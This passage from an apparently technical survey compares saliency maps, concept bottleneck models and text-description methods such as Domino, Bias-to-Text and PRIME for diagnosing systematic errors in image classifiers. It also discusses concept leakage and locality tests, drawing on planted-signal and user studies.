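Young and colleagues trained 30 networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, and all 30 mislabelled the same mole as a melanoma. The Grad-CAM map covered almost the whole lesion, so they considered it clinically meaningless. They noticed themselves that the mole had more than one type of pigment pattern, which can be a sign of melanoma. A concept prediction for mixed pigment patterns could have shown whether the networks had detected this sign.

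A saliency map also describes a single image, while a systematic error involves many. An analyst can average the predictions for the concept "medium size" over forty misclassified birds and compare the result with the average for correctly classified ones. Averaging forty maps would mostly produce a blur, because the birds stand in different places. The analyst has to look at the maps one by one to work out what the bright areas have in common, which Young and colleagues expect to become impractical for large test sets.

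### Why a missing feature rarely appears on a map

Some errors happen because the network fails to detect something. Suppose a network labels a waterbird "landbird" because it misses the bird's webbed feet. The feature map for webbed feet then contains only zeros. "Webbed feet" has the largest weight in the table above, but zero times any weight is zero, so the undetected feet don't appear on the Grad-CAM map.

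Gradient maps can also fail to show that a feature is missing. Many networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, and their slope is also zero below it. A detector for webbed feet that stays below its threshold therefore adds nothing to the map. Integrated Gradients with a black starting image gives every black pixel a value of zero, so it cannot show that a white stroke is missing from a handwritten digit.

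A concept model reports the absence of a concept in the same way as its presence. For the uncoloured pairs of ones in MNIST-Sum, the informative prediction was "red: absent". A saliency map of such an image might mark the two digits, but it would not show that the missing colour affected the network's output. An analyst could compare it with the map of a red pair, but would first have to suspect that colour mattered. The concept model has an advantage here only because someone had included "red" in its list of concepts.

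### Tests with planted signals

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then gave the matching label to 97% of backgrounds without an animal, so it had learned the background.

They compared saliency maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. In a second comparison, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98, but the ideal map there was partly based on each method's own map of the empty background, which makes agreement easier.

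The maps were less useful for finding mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and computed maps for some of them. These maps closely resembled those from a network trained with the right labels, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then asked whether explanations reveal a flaw that the analyst does not already suspect. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates a child's stage of bone development. To produce a flawed model, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

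They also checked that each flawed model relied on its signal by adding the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as flawed if it then reassigned more than 85% of these images to the planted class, and as sound if it reassigned fewer than 10% for any signal.

The table shows how closely two kinds of map matched an ideal map that marks only the hospital tag. All the images contained the tag, but only the flawed model relied on it.

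| Dataset | Gradient map, flawed model | Gradient map, sound model | Guided Backpropagation, flawed model | Guided Backpropagation, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The saliency maps marked the tag for both the flawed and the sound models. On the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better than the flawed model's did. This may be because a tag has sharp edges, and Young and colleagues note that many saliency maps act as edge detectors that depend little on what the model has learned. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. None of the four map methods in the study reliably revealed the background blur.

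Adebayo and colleagues also computed maps for images without the tag, to simulate an analyst who does not know about the tag and has no tagged images. This is the closest the experiments come to testing an absence. With Guided Backpropagation, the maps of the flawed and sound models were fairly similar (0.64 to 0.75), so nothing would have alerted the analyst. With the other three methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the study's scale.

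The maps from those three methods therefore did differ between the two models, although Adebayo and colleagues conclude that all four methods fail in this situation. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because an analyst usually has no sound copy of the model to compare it with. Young and colleagues also found clear differences between the maps of three networks that performed equally well, so different maps don't necessarily indicate different reliability.

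The 2022 study applied the same test to concept activation vectors. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six clinical concepts, such as the wrist and certain finger joints, and the study added the planted signals as concepts. The concept scores distinguished the flawed models from the sound one for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. They also produced fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, because the sound model's scores did not suggest that it relied on the planted signals.

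But when the researchers compared only the clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between flawed and sound models. A model that relied on a hospital tag had normal-looking scores for wrists and finger joints, so concept scores missed the flaw whenever nobody tested the right concept. Adebayo and colleagues point out that some methods find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. These methods could find a tag, but probably not a blur.

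### What people concluded from the explanations

The 2022 study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

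| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the signals and saw concept scores rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. Participants who had not been told about the signals did not clearly reject it, whichever explanation they saw.

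The medians also support a more cautious reading, in which maps and concept scores seem to have raised some doubt even among uninformed participants, but not enough for them to reject the flawed model. With either type of explanation, the flawed model's median rating was one point lower than the sound one's, whether or not participants knew about the signals. Informed participants who saw concept scores were stricter with both models, which is partly why their rating for the flawed one fell to 2.

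The 54 participants in the 2020 study reacted similarly. They gave the model that relied on backgrounds a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of map. Most said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, but mainly because they could see that it predicted the wrong dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task they know nothing about.

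Participants may miss a flaw because the explanation lacks the necessary information, or because they overlook that information. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities by training a program to do the participants' task with the same information. One task was to judge whether a model's training records contained an error in which missing ages were filled in with the average age. The explanations included SHAP scores, which estimate how much each entry in a record contributed to the model's prediction.

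The program was right 63.2% of the time with the explanation of one record, 84% with ten and 99.8% with a hundred. People who saw SHAP scores for 1,000 records were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 40.7% for people who saw only the model's predictions. The explanations helped, but people used only part of the available information.

The result also shows how much combining many explanations can improve a diagnosis. The explanations were easy to combine here because "age" is the same column in every record. Concept predictions, unlike pixels, also have a fixed meaning from one photograph to the next.

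These experiments are several years old, and neither of the studies by Adebayo and colleagues included Grad-CAM. More recent work covers parts of the question. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas regardless of the classifier. This group did worse than people who saw no explanation, so an uninformative map can do harm.

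In a user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants looked for spurious concepts in two kinds of model. One used named concepts, including some likely spurious ones that the researchers had added. For the other, participants saw unnamed image patches and marked those that did not focus on the right object. The instructions used wolves in snow as an example of a spurious correlation, so these participants were more like the informed group in the 2022 study than the uninformed one.

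The automated search in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* involves no human inspection. Its examples include the ImageNet classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". None of these three works compares informed and uninformed participants, so they neither confirm nor overturn the main result of 2022.

### Finding an artefact that nobody had listed

The strongest argument for saliency maps is that they can draw attention to a feature nobody thought to name. Young and colleagues' 30 skin networks performed about equally well overall, but their maps sometimes differed greatly. One network correctly identified a melanoma with 0.999 confidence. Another, with the same overall performance, labelled a melanoma as a harmless mole with 0.996 confidence, and its map highlighted the dark corners of the image.

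Dark corners have no medical meaning, so a dermatologist listing concepts would be unlikely to include them. A concept model without this concept could at best reveal the problem indirectly, for example through mistakes in other concepts. On the saliency map, the corners stand out because they are so far from the lesion.

Young and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a spurious correlation. The map makes this plausible, but the tests with hospital tags show that maps can mark things a model does not use. An analyst could get more direct evidence by cropping the corners or filling them with skin colour and checking whether the label changes. If it does, the analyst could add "dark corners" to the concept list and compare error rates on images with and without them.

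Most of the maps in the skin study were less clear, and the method works best for visible artefacts that lie away from the object. Young and colleagues therefore suggest using maps mainly as a warning. A map centred on an irrelevant area is a reason to distrust the prediction, but one centred on the lesion does not prove that the network used medically relevant features.

### Maps for a single concept

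Several methods combine saliency maps with concept-based explanations to show where in an image a network detects a given concept. In their basic form, they compute a saliency map for a concept score instead of a class score.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, developed such a method for ordinary networks. A concept activation vector assumes that a flat boundary separates the examples with a concept from those without it. This may be untrue of "stripes", for instance, if the network stores tigers and zebras in separate places. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead measure whether an image's activations h lie closer to examples with the concept or to examples without it:

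ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, h⁺_n) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, h⁻_n).

The N examples with the concept have activations h⁺_n, and the N examples without it have activations h⁻_n. The function κ increases as two sets of activations get closer. If ρ is positive, the image resembles the examples with the concept. Any standard method, such as Integrated Gradients, can show which pixels raise or lower ρ. For "white breast", it would ideally highlight the bird's breast.

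In tests on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and birds, the concept maps correlated weakly with ordinary saliency maps (below 0.25). Maps for related concepts were more alike, with a correlation of 0.71 between "loop" and "curvature" in digits. The maps therefore differ between concepts in a sensible way, but this does not show that each one marks the right place.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, automate more of the process. A language model proposes concepts for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program finds them in the images. The concept vector is the average activation for segments with the concept minus the average for segments showing other concepts. Averaging this vector over all positions leaves one weight v_h for each feature map A_h, and the concept's map is

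M(x) = ReLU(Σ v_h A_h(x)).

This resembles the Grad-CAM formula, except that the weights come from the concept rather than the class. To show where the concept also affects the label, the program multiplies this map by a second one that measures influence on the class score. It also blanks out the concept's area and records how far the class probability falls.

A saliency map for a single concept can help show when the network has missed a feature. If a bird has webbed feet but the map for "webbed feet" is blank, the network has probably failed to detect them. A blank area on an ordinary saliency map is harder to interpret.

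But ConEx selects concepts partly by how well they cover the object itself, so it is likely to leave out a lake in the background. This is a drawback for diagnosing errors, because an analyst needs to know if the network relies on the lake. Elisha and colleagues, however, regard leaving out spurious correlations as an advantage of their explanations.

In a test with 58 people, participants matched a highlighted area to the right concept 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier methods. The test measured whether people understood the maps, not whether they could use them to find a model's flaws.

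Other methods need no prepared list. Concept relevance propagation, for example, traces the class score backwards through the network but keeps only the part that passes through a chosen internal unit. The resulting map shows which pixels affected the label through that unit, and a person then uses example images to work out what the unit responds to.

Herdt and Otero Baguer similarly extract six patterns that support a class and illustrate each with a small image crop. To test whether the crops capture what the network uses, they took crops only from images that the network had not assigned to the class. For "basketball", the crops came from images labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. The network labelled a picture combining these crops "basketball", and the same test succeeded for 710 of 1,000 classes.

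In a concept bottleneck model, each concept has its own output, so an analyst can compute a gradient or Grad-CAM map for it. Such a map could help explain why the encoder predicts "medium size" for small landbirds. A map that is bright along the bird's outline would suggest that the error comes from how the encoder processes the bird itself, while one that is bright over a lake behind the bird would support the suspicion that the encoder infers size from the background. The analyst can test this by pasting the same cut-out bird onto a forest background and checking whether the size prediction changes.

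## What do descriptions in words add, and when do they name the wrong cause?

A saliency map marks a region without naming what is in it, while a text description gives a name, such as "bamboo" or "flower". The name comes from a second model that has no access to the classifier's internal computation. Text descriptions therefore work for almost any classifier, but the property they name may only occur alongside the cause of the errors.

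### Finding a group first and a phrase second

Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps. First, CLIP turns each validation image into an embedding, a list of numbers z.

Second, Domino fits overlapping clouds to the images, much as CB-SLICE does, but takes the labels into account. It looks for the slices S_j that maximise

Σ ln Σ P(S_j) N(z | μ_j, V_j) P(y | S_j)^γ P(ŷ | S_j)^γ,

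where the outer sum runs over the images and the inner sum over the slices, y is the true label and ŷ the predicted one. If γ is zero, Domino groups images only by their content. The larger γ is, the more the labels count. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, and advise lowering it if the slices look incoherent and raising it if they contain too few errors.

Third, Domino describes each slice. It averages the embeddings of the slice's images, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding t gives the largest value of

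t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class).

To see why the subtraction matters, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for "bird" and one for "forest". If the slice average is (0.8, 0.6) and the class average is (0.9, 0.1), the difference is (−0.1, 0.5).

| Phrase | Embedding | Score without subtraction | Score with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a bird" | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| "a photo of a forest" | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
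| "a photo of a bird in a forest" | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 | 0.28 |

Without the subtraction, both phrases about birds rank above "a photo of a forest", even though every image in the class shows a bird. Subtracting moves the forest phrase to the top of the ranking.

Domino can only choose from a prepared list of phrases. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues combined "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. For chest X-rays, they used 159,830 texts from doctors' reports. In tests on ordinary photographs with known error groups, Domino ranked the group's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of error. In more than 40% of cases, the name was not in the top ten.

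Some of the other phrases make little sense. Chen and colleagues cite "a photo of setup by banana" as an example from earlier research. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) suggests one reason, that closeness in CLIP's space only roughly matches what people would call similar. It compared pairs of CelebA photographs that shared at least five attributes with random pairs. The pairs with shared attributes were farther apart 34% of the time, where 50% would mean shared attributes made no difference. A cluster can therefore contain images that no single phrase describes well.

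### Captioning the errors and scoring the words

Bias-to-Text needs neither clusters nor a prepared list of phrases. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, start with the misclassified images of one class. A captioning model, ClipCap, describes each image in a sentence, and a second program extracts up to 20 keywords from the sentences. CLIP then scores each keyword a:

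s(a) = sim(a, D_wrong) − sim(a, D_correct).

D_wrong is the set of misclassified images in the class, D_correct is the set of correctly classified ones, and sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword's embedding and the images' embeddings. A keyword that fits all the images equally well scores about zero.

For the waterbird class in the Waterbirds dataset, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61, "bamboo" 2.85, "forest" 2.27 and "bird" −0.09. (The difference between two cosine similarities cannot exceed 2, so the published scores were probably multiplied by 100, as is common with CLIP.) "Bamboo" is more specific than the dataset's label for these backgrounds, "land".

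Kim and colleagues checked the score against another measure, which tests how well an image's similarity to "bamboo" predicts that the classifier labels it correctly, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.29, so the classifier failed more often on images that resembled "bamboo". Across all the keywords, this measure and the score had a correlation of −0.95. The check confirms that the keyword is associated with the errors, but it doesn't show that bamboo causes them, because both numbers summarise the same CLIP similarities for the same correctly and incorrectly classified images and would agree closely either way.

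The main keywords hardly depended on the captioning model. All five models that Kim and colleagues tested produced "forest" and "bamboo" for waterbirds and "beach" for landbirds, although only ClipCap produced "rainforest" and "lake". The scoring model mattered more for weak keywords. For misclassified blond people in CelebA, "face" scored −0.28 with CLIP and 1.46 with BLIP-2.

### Searching combinations of tags

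Bias-to-Text scores each keyword separately, but some failures appear only when several properties occur together. PRIME looks for these failures by describing images before grouping them, the reverse of Domino's order. A tagging model lists what each image contains, such as "grass", "zoo" or "walking", and a program then measures the classifier's accuracy for every combination of up to four common tags.

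A set of tags S counts as a failure mode of class c if it meets two conditions:

A_S ≤ A_c − a, and A_(S without t) ≥ A_S + b for every tag t in S.

A_c is the accuracy on the whole class, and A_S is the accuracy on images with all the tags in S. The first condition requires a large drop in accuracy. The second removes superfluous tags by requiring that leaving out any tag makes the images noticeably easier to classify. Rezaei and colleagues usually set b to 10 percentage points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four. They also require a minimum number of images.

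The search covered 88,400 images of 17 kinds of animals. With *a* set to 30 points and a minimum of 30 images, it found 132 failure modes in under five minutes. One was black apes hanging from a branch, for which accuracy fell from 86.2% to 41.9%. On new images of apes, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, 55% to 56% with any two, and 69% to 73% with only one, so "black" alone would have been a poor description of this failure.

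HiBug2 also starts with tags, but it has a GPT model propose the attributes. The model compares pairs of images from the dataset and suggests properties of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as sharpness. It then tags every image. The program's search drops any combination of tags with fewer than ten images, since adding another tag cannot make the group larger. With four attributes, this search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

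Chen and colleagues found 1,086 combinations of three tags on which a ResNet-18 was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than average on five classes of bears from ImageNet. They found 499 such combinations for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. In one combination, the ResNet-18 confused white teddy bears holding nothing with polar bears.

Some of the 1,086 descriptions may be due to chance, and many must overlap, because the search considers a great many small groups. The ResNet-18 was 78% accurate on a separate test set. If it was equally accurate here, about one in twenty random groups of ten images would meet the threshold by chance.

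Comparing several models can reveal a little more about the causes. The worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, but by only 31% among the three bear classifiers. Chen and colleagues infer that the detectors fail because some images, such as those with hidden objects, are hard for any model, while the classifiers' errors depend more on their training data.

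### Using words from medical reports

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* adapts Domino to chest X-rays. It can join the embeddings of the image, the doctor's report and the technical metadata before clustering. To describe a slice, it looks for words that carry more weight in the texts of its misclassified images than in those of correctly classified images of the same class:

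DS(t) = μ_err(t) − μ_ref(t).

Here μ is the average TF-IDF weight of the word t. A word's TF-IDF weight is high if the word is frequent in one text and rare in the others. The program then compares the words with the images, using almost the same score as Bias-to-Text.

The study planted three kinds of error and repeated each experiment 100 times. When the classifier had learned to associate medical devices with the absence of a collapsed lung, the method returned words such as "tube" and "line". When side views of enlarged hearts were rare in training, it returned "lateral", which was easy to find because the metadata record the view.

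In the third experiment, 30% of the frontal images with an abnormal finding had the wrong training label. The most distinctive word was "portable". Portable machines usually take frontal images, so a radiologist could work out that the word stood for the frontal view. A developer who didn't know this might look for a fault in the portable machines instead of in the training labels.

### Why a shared property need not be the cause

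Text description methods use only the classifier's outputs, so two classifiers that give the same labels to the same images get the same description, even if one responds to trees and the other to dim light. The description is a second model's summary of what the failed inputs have in common, whereas a concept prediction in a bottleneck model is a value the classifier used to compute the label.

A property that misclassified images share can accompany the cause of the errors without being the cause. In an invented example, a classifier mislabels half of all waterbirds in dark images and 5% of those in bright ones, whatever the background. Forests are usually darker than lakes, so it would mislabel waterbirds more often in forests, even though the cause is darkness.

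| Background | Errors in dark images | Errors in bright images | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 40 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 41 of 100 |
| Water | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 14 of 100 |

Forest images have nearly three times as many errors as water images, so "forest" would be an accurate description of the failures. But among images of the same brightness, the background makes no difference. Training on more bright forest images would not help the classifier with dark ones.

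PRIME would partly avoid this mistake if its tagging model recognised dark images. It would reject the combination "dark" and "forest", because removing "forest" doesn't make the images easier to classify, but it could still report "forest" on its own. The accuracy is 72.5% for the whole class, 59% in forests and 50% in the dark. PRIME therefore reports only "dark" if the required accuracy drop, a, is 20 points, and both tags if it is 10 points. If the tagging model had no word for "dark", "forest" would be the only explanation PRIME could report.

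In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) count a sentence as describing a failure mode if the model's performance on images that fit the sentence is lower than its overall average by more than a margin β. "A bird in a forest" would be a correct answer in the example above for any β below 13.5 points. This definition is useful for finding risky inputs, but it doesn't distinguish a cause from something that occurs alongside it, so a method can score perfectly without identifying any cause.

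Their method compares each cluster of hard images with the nearest cluster of easy ones, while Domino compares it with the class average. This helps if the two clusters are otherwise similar, because the description then leaves out the properties they share. For example, comparing a cluster of dark forest images with a cluster of bright ones would no longer yield "forest". The method can use the model's confidence in place of true labels, but like Domino it needs a prepared list of sentences.

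### When the second model makes the same mistake

A description can also misidentify the bird, as one of Kim and colleagues' results shows. The highest-scoring keyword they list for misclassified landbirds is "seagull" (3.10), ahead of "beach" (2.45). But gulls count as waterbirds in this dataset, so none of these landbirds can be a gull. The captioning model probably mistook the birds for gulls because they were near water, the same kind of mistake the classifier made. CLIP then scored the word highly, perhaps for the same reason. A developer who believed the keyword would conclude that the classifier fails on gulls.

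Other keywords are wrong if taken literally but still useful. Kim and colleagues applied an ImageNet classifier to images of household objects from countries with different incomes. For misclassified wardrobes, the method returned the keyword "cave", because wardrobes from poorer countries often stand in dark places. Here too, a word for a place may have described the lighting.

A keyword can also name the opposite of what the classifier relied on. When a hair-colour classifier failed on blond men, the keyword was "man", although the classifier had learned to associate blond hair with women. Kim and colleagues point this out in a footnote. The keyword identifies the people the classifier failed on, and the analyst has to infer which missing attribute it relied on. A bottleneck model with the right concepts could list that attribute as absent, but captions seldom mention what a picture lacks,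 and PRIME mainly looks for tags whose presence lowers accuracy.

The second model's independence also has benefits. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP's embeddings with the classifier's own activations, Domino recovered the known groups much less precisely, though the gap was far smaller for errors caused by a spurious correlation. A classifier has to represent an attribute it relies on, but it may hardly represent a rare one that it has never learned to use. The second model can still represent that rare attribute.

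### "Native" and "man"

Konforti and colleagues compare their concept explanations with those of two text methods, Bias-to-Text and Domino. For one group of women whom the model had classified as men, Bias-to-Text returned "native" and Domino returned "man". Konforti and colleagues consider both explanations incorrect and warn that the auxiliary models may have passed on social biases. Eyuboglu and colleagues earlier raised the same concern about Domino, because CLIP learned from images and text on the web.

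The example shows that a text description can be useless or even offensive, but it is weak evidence that concept explanations are more accurate. The comparison consists of a few pictures with keywords and no measurements, and Konforti and colleagues chose the groups with CB-SLICE's own informativeness score. This group of women also does not match any of the known error groups, so although "native" and "man" are implausible explanations, there is no known true cause to compare them with.

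Domino was also at a disadvantage. It had to describe groups that CB-SLICE had formed, and its sentences came from CB-SLICE's list of concepts, which removed Domino's main advantage, a much larger vocabulary.

The candidate sentences may have produced the answer "man". For each CelebA concept, Konforti and colleagues wrote one sentence about a male and one about a female, so half of the candidates described men. Domino subtracts the class average before it looks for a sentence. For a group of women who look less typical of their class, what remains may point away from "female" and so towards the sentences about males. Sentences about "a person" would have avoided this problem.

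On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE traced the errors on some landbirds to concepts such as "medium size", while the text methods returned words such as "beach" and "ocean" for the same birds. These words identify a real error slice, but they fit the correctly labelled landbirds on water equally well.

This is partly because Konforti and colleagues had Bias-to-Text compare the errors with all correctly classified landbirds, of which only about 4% were on water, so any word for water was bound to score highly. If an analyst reran the method only on landbirds in front of water, comparing the misclassified ones with the correctly classified ones, "water" would score close to zero. A property of the birds might then come first, provided that the captions mention it. But captions rarely describe a bird's size, so the method might still miss the explanation that CB-SLICE found.

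CB-SLICE's keywords can also name something that occurs alongside the cause rather than the cause itself. But an analyst can test "medium size" by intervening to change that concept's value, which isn't possible for "beach" in an ordinary classifier because it has no such value.

### What words can name that a concept list cannot

The best argument for text descriptions is that they require little. Domino needs only images, their true labels and the classifier's predictions, so it can examine a commercial system that gives no access to its internals. Bias-to-Text needs the same inputs and runs quickly. Captioning the 19,867 validation images in CelebA took Kim and colleagues about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and extracting and scoring the keywords took less than a minute. Using a concept bottleneck model would require concept labels for the training images and, for most existing classifiers,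 training a new model.

Captions can also mention things that nobody thought to put on a list of concepts. When CLIP itself classified ImageNet images, it mistook some ants for bees, and the keyword for these errors was "flower". A list of concepts for insects might include wings, stripes and the number of legs, but could easily leave out the plant underneath. The keyword was "playground" for horizontal bars that CLIP mistook for swings, and "baby" for stethoscopes that it mistook for dummies.

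Sometimes a keyword shows that the classifier was right and the label was wrong. For ImageNet images labelled "fly" that CLIP classified as bees, the method returned "bee", and the images did show bees. Assigning concept labels by class would repeat the mistake, because an image labelled "fly" would get the attributes of a fly.

These advantages depend on how well the second model handles the subject. Kim and colleagues expect captions to be less informative for medical and satellite images, which are rare on the web. Rezaei and colleagues also note that a tag does not always describe the main object. For example, "white" may refer to a fox or to something behind it.

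A description in words can also be used to generate new test images. Rezaei and colleagues turned some of PRIME's tag combinations into captions and generated 50 images for each. The classifier did worse on these than on images of combinations it usually handled well. This is better evidence than a high similarity score, because the images were not part of the search. But asking an image generator for a dark forest changes both the darkness and the trees, so even this test does not show which of them causes the errors.

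An analyst could instead edit the ant photographs, replacing the flower with bare ground and leaving the ant untouched. If CLIP then labels the insect "ant", the flower contributed to the error. The analyst could then add "flower" to the concept list of a bottleneck model, or learn a concept vector for it, and check whether the same association affects other insects.

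## When do the concept predictions themselves mislead?

A bottleneck model's explanation shows the values the model used, but the names of those values may not be accurate. A value can depend on something other than the concept it is named after, or on that concept plus something else. Adding "flower" to a concept list therefore helps only if the value called "flower" responds to flowers.

### Leakage

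Suppose a bottleneck model includes the concept "wings". Every bird has wings, so the concept cannot distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. But the encoder predicts about 0.9 for waterbirds and 0.6 for landbirds, perhaps because wings stand out better against water. The label predictor can then label any bird with a value above 0.75 a waterbird and be right most of the time.

| Bird | Value for "wings" | Label | Rounded value |
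|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.9 | Waterbird (right) | 1 |
| Landbird | 0.6 | Landbird (right) | 1 |
| Landbird in bright light | 0.8 | Waterbird (wrong) | 1 |

The third bird would mislead an analyst because the encoder correctly predicted wings, so the error looks like a label predictor failure. The real cause is whatever raised the value from 0.6 to 0.8, here the light, which the concept list doesn't include. Interventions can also mislead. If the analyst sets the second bird's value to 1, which is its true value, the label changes from right to wrong.

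This problem is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a concept prediction Ĉ tells more about the label Y than the true concept C does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For "wings", the right-hand side is zero. In inter-concept leakage, the value for one concept contains information about another.

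Joint training encourages leakage because the encoder can improve label prediction by encoding extra information about the label in the concept values. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the encoder was trained without the labels. Their task was to tell odd from even digits, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always absent and a label predictor should have done no better than chance, 50%. With the encoder's probabilities as input, it reached 69% accuracy. The probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it still varies with how much each remaining digit resembles a 4.

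### What rounding fixes and what it costs

Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 removes these gradations. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), concepts that were uninformative by design still gave high accuracy when predicted as probabilities, but accuracy fell to about 50% when those probabilities were rounded.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the downside on photographs of 200 bird species. In the table, "soft" models pass on probabilities, and "hard" models pass on only 0 or 1.

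| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 got at least one concept wrong on almost every photograph but named the species correctly on 82.1% of them. Its concept values evidently served as a code for the species.

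The plain hard model was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the best soft one. Rounding may reduce accuracy by more than this, because Havasi and colleagues gave the hard models a larger label predictor. Their autoregressive model recovers most of the loss by predicting each concept based on the earlier ones, so it can learn that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. Training it took about five times as long as training a soft model.

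Some unintended information survives when concept probabilities are rounded to 0 or 1. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by cutting the space of pixel values at random and labelling each image by the side it fell on. With 100 such concepts, odd digits could be told from even ones with 78.3% accuracy using 0-or-1 values, compared with 92.4% using probabilities. The true values of these concepts already carry the information, so this is not task leakage in the strict sense, but it shows that a long list of concepts can support accurate labels even if the concepts mean nothing. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) similarly warns that irrelevant concepts can pass on unintended information after rounding.

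Rounding also doesn't remove the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder wrongly predicts "medium size" mainly for landbirds on lakes, the rounded value still contains information about the background that the label predictor can use. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) would not count this as leakage, because it defines leakage as the information about the label that the probabilities add to the rounded values.

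Konforti and colleagues' models round the concept predictions, which limits leakage into the label, but CB-SLICE groups the errors by unrounded logits. Two images with the same rounded predictions can therefore fall into different slices because of information that the concept names do not describe.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage using the concepts whose true values have least to do with the label. It trains one linear classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the predicted values. If the second classifier predicts the label much better, the concept predictions leak. In one example from the paper, a model supported the label "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the value for "young".

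### Borrowed cues

Rounding does not help if the encoder relies on the wrong part of the image. If most webbed feet in the training images appear near water, the encoder can predict "webbed feet" from the water, and the value will be close to 1 whether it comes from the feet or the water.

The species-level labels in the bird datasets encourage the encoder to predict a concept from other parts of the image. A gull whose feet are under water is still labeled "webbed feet: present", and the encoder can match that label only by using the rest of the bird or its surroundings.

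Suppose the model mislabels a gull in a forest, with its feet clearly visible. The encoder predicted "webbed feet: absent" because there is no water. An analyst would conclude that the encoder has trouble recognising feet and might collect close-ups of feet, although it needs images of webbed feet away from water.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines the concept. Pixels outside this region should not affect the concept's prediction, and they developed three tests to check whether they do.

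- The first test changes the pixels outside the region so as to move the prediction as far as possible.
- The second takes real images with the same true value for a concept and records the largest difference between their predictions.
- The third hides parts of the image behind a constant colour. It compares the effect of hiding the concept's own region with the effect of hiding the region of another concept that does not overlap with it.

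In an invented example of the third test, the prediction for "webbed feet" is 0.90. It falls to 0.85 if the feet are hidden and to 0.30 if the lake is hidden, so the prediction depends mostly on the lake.

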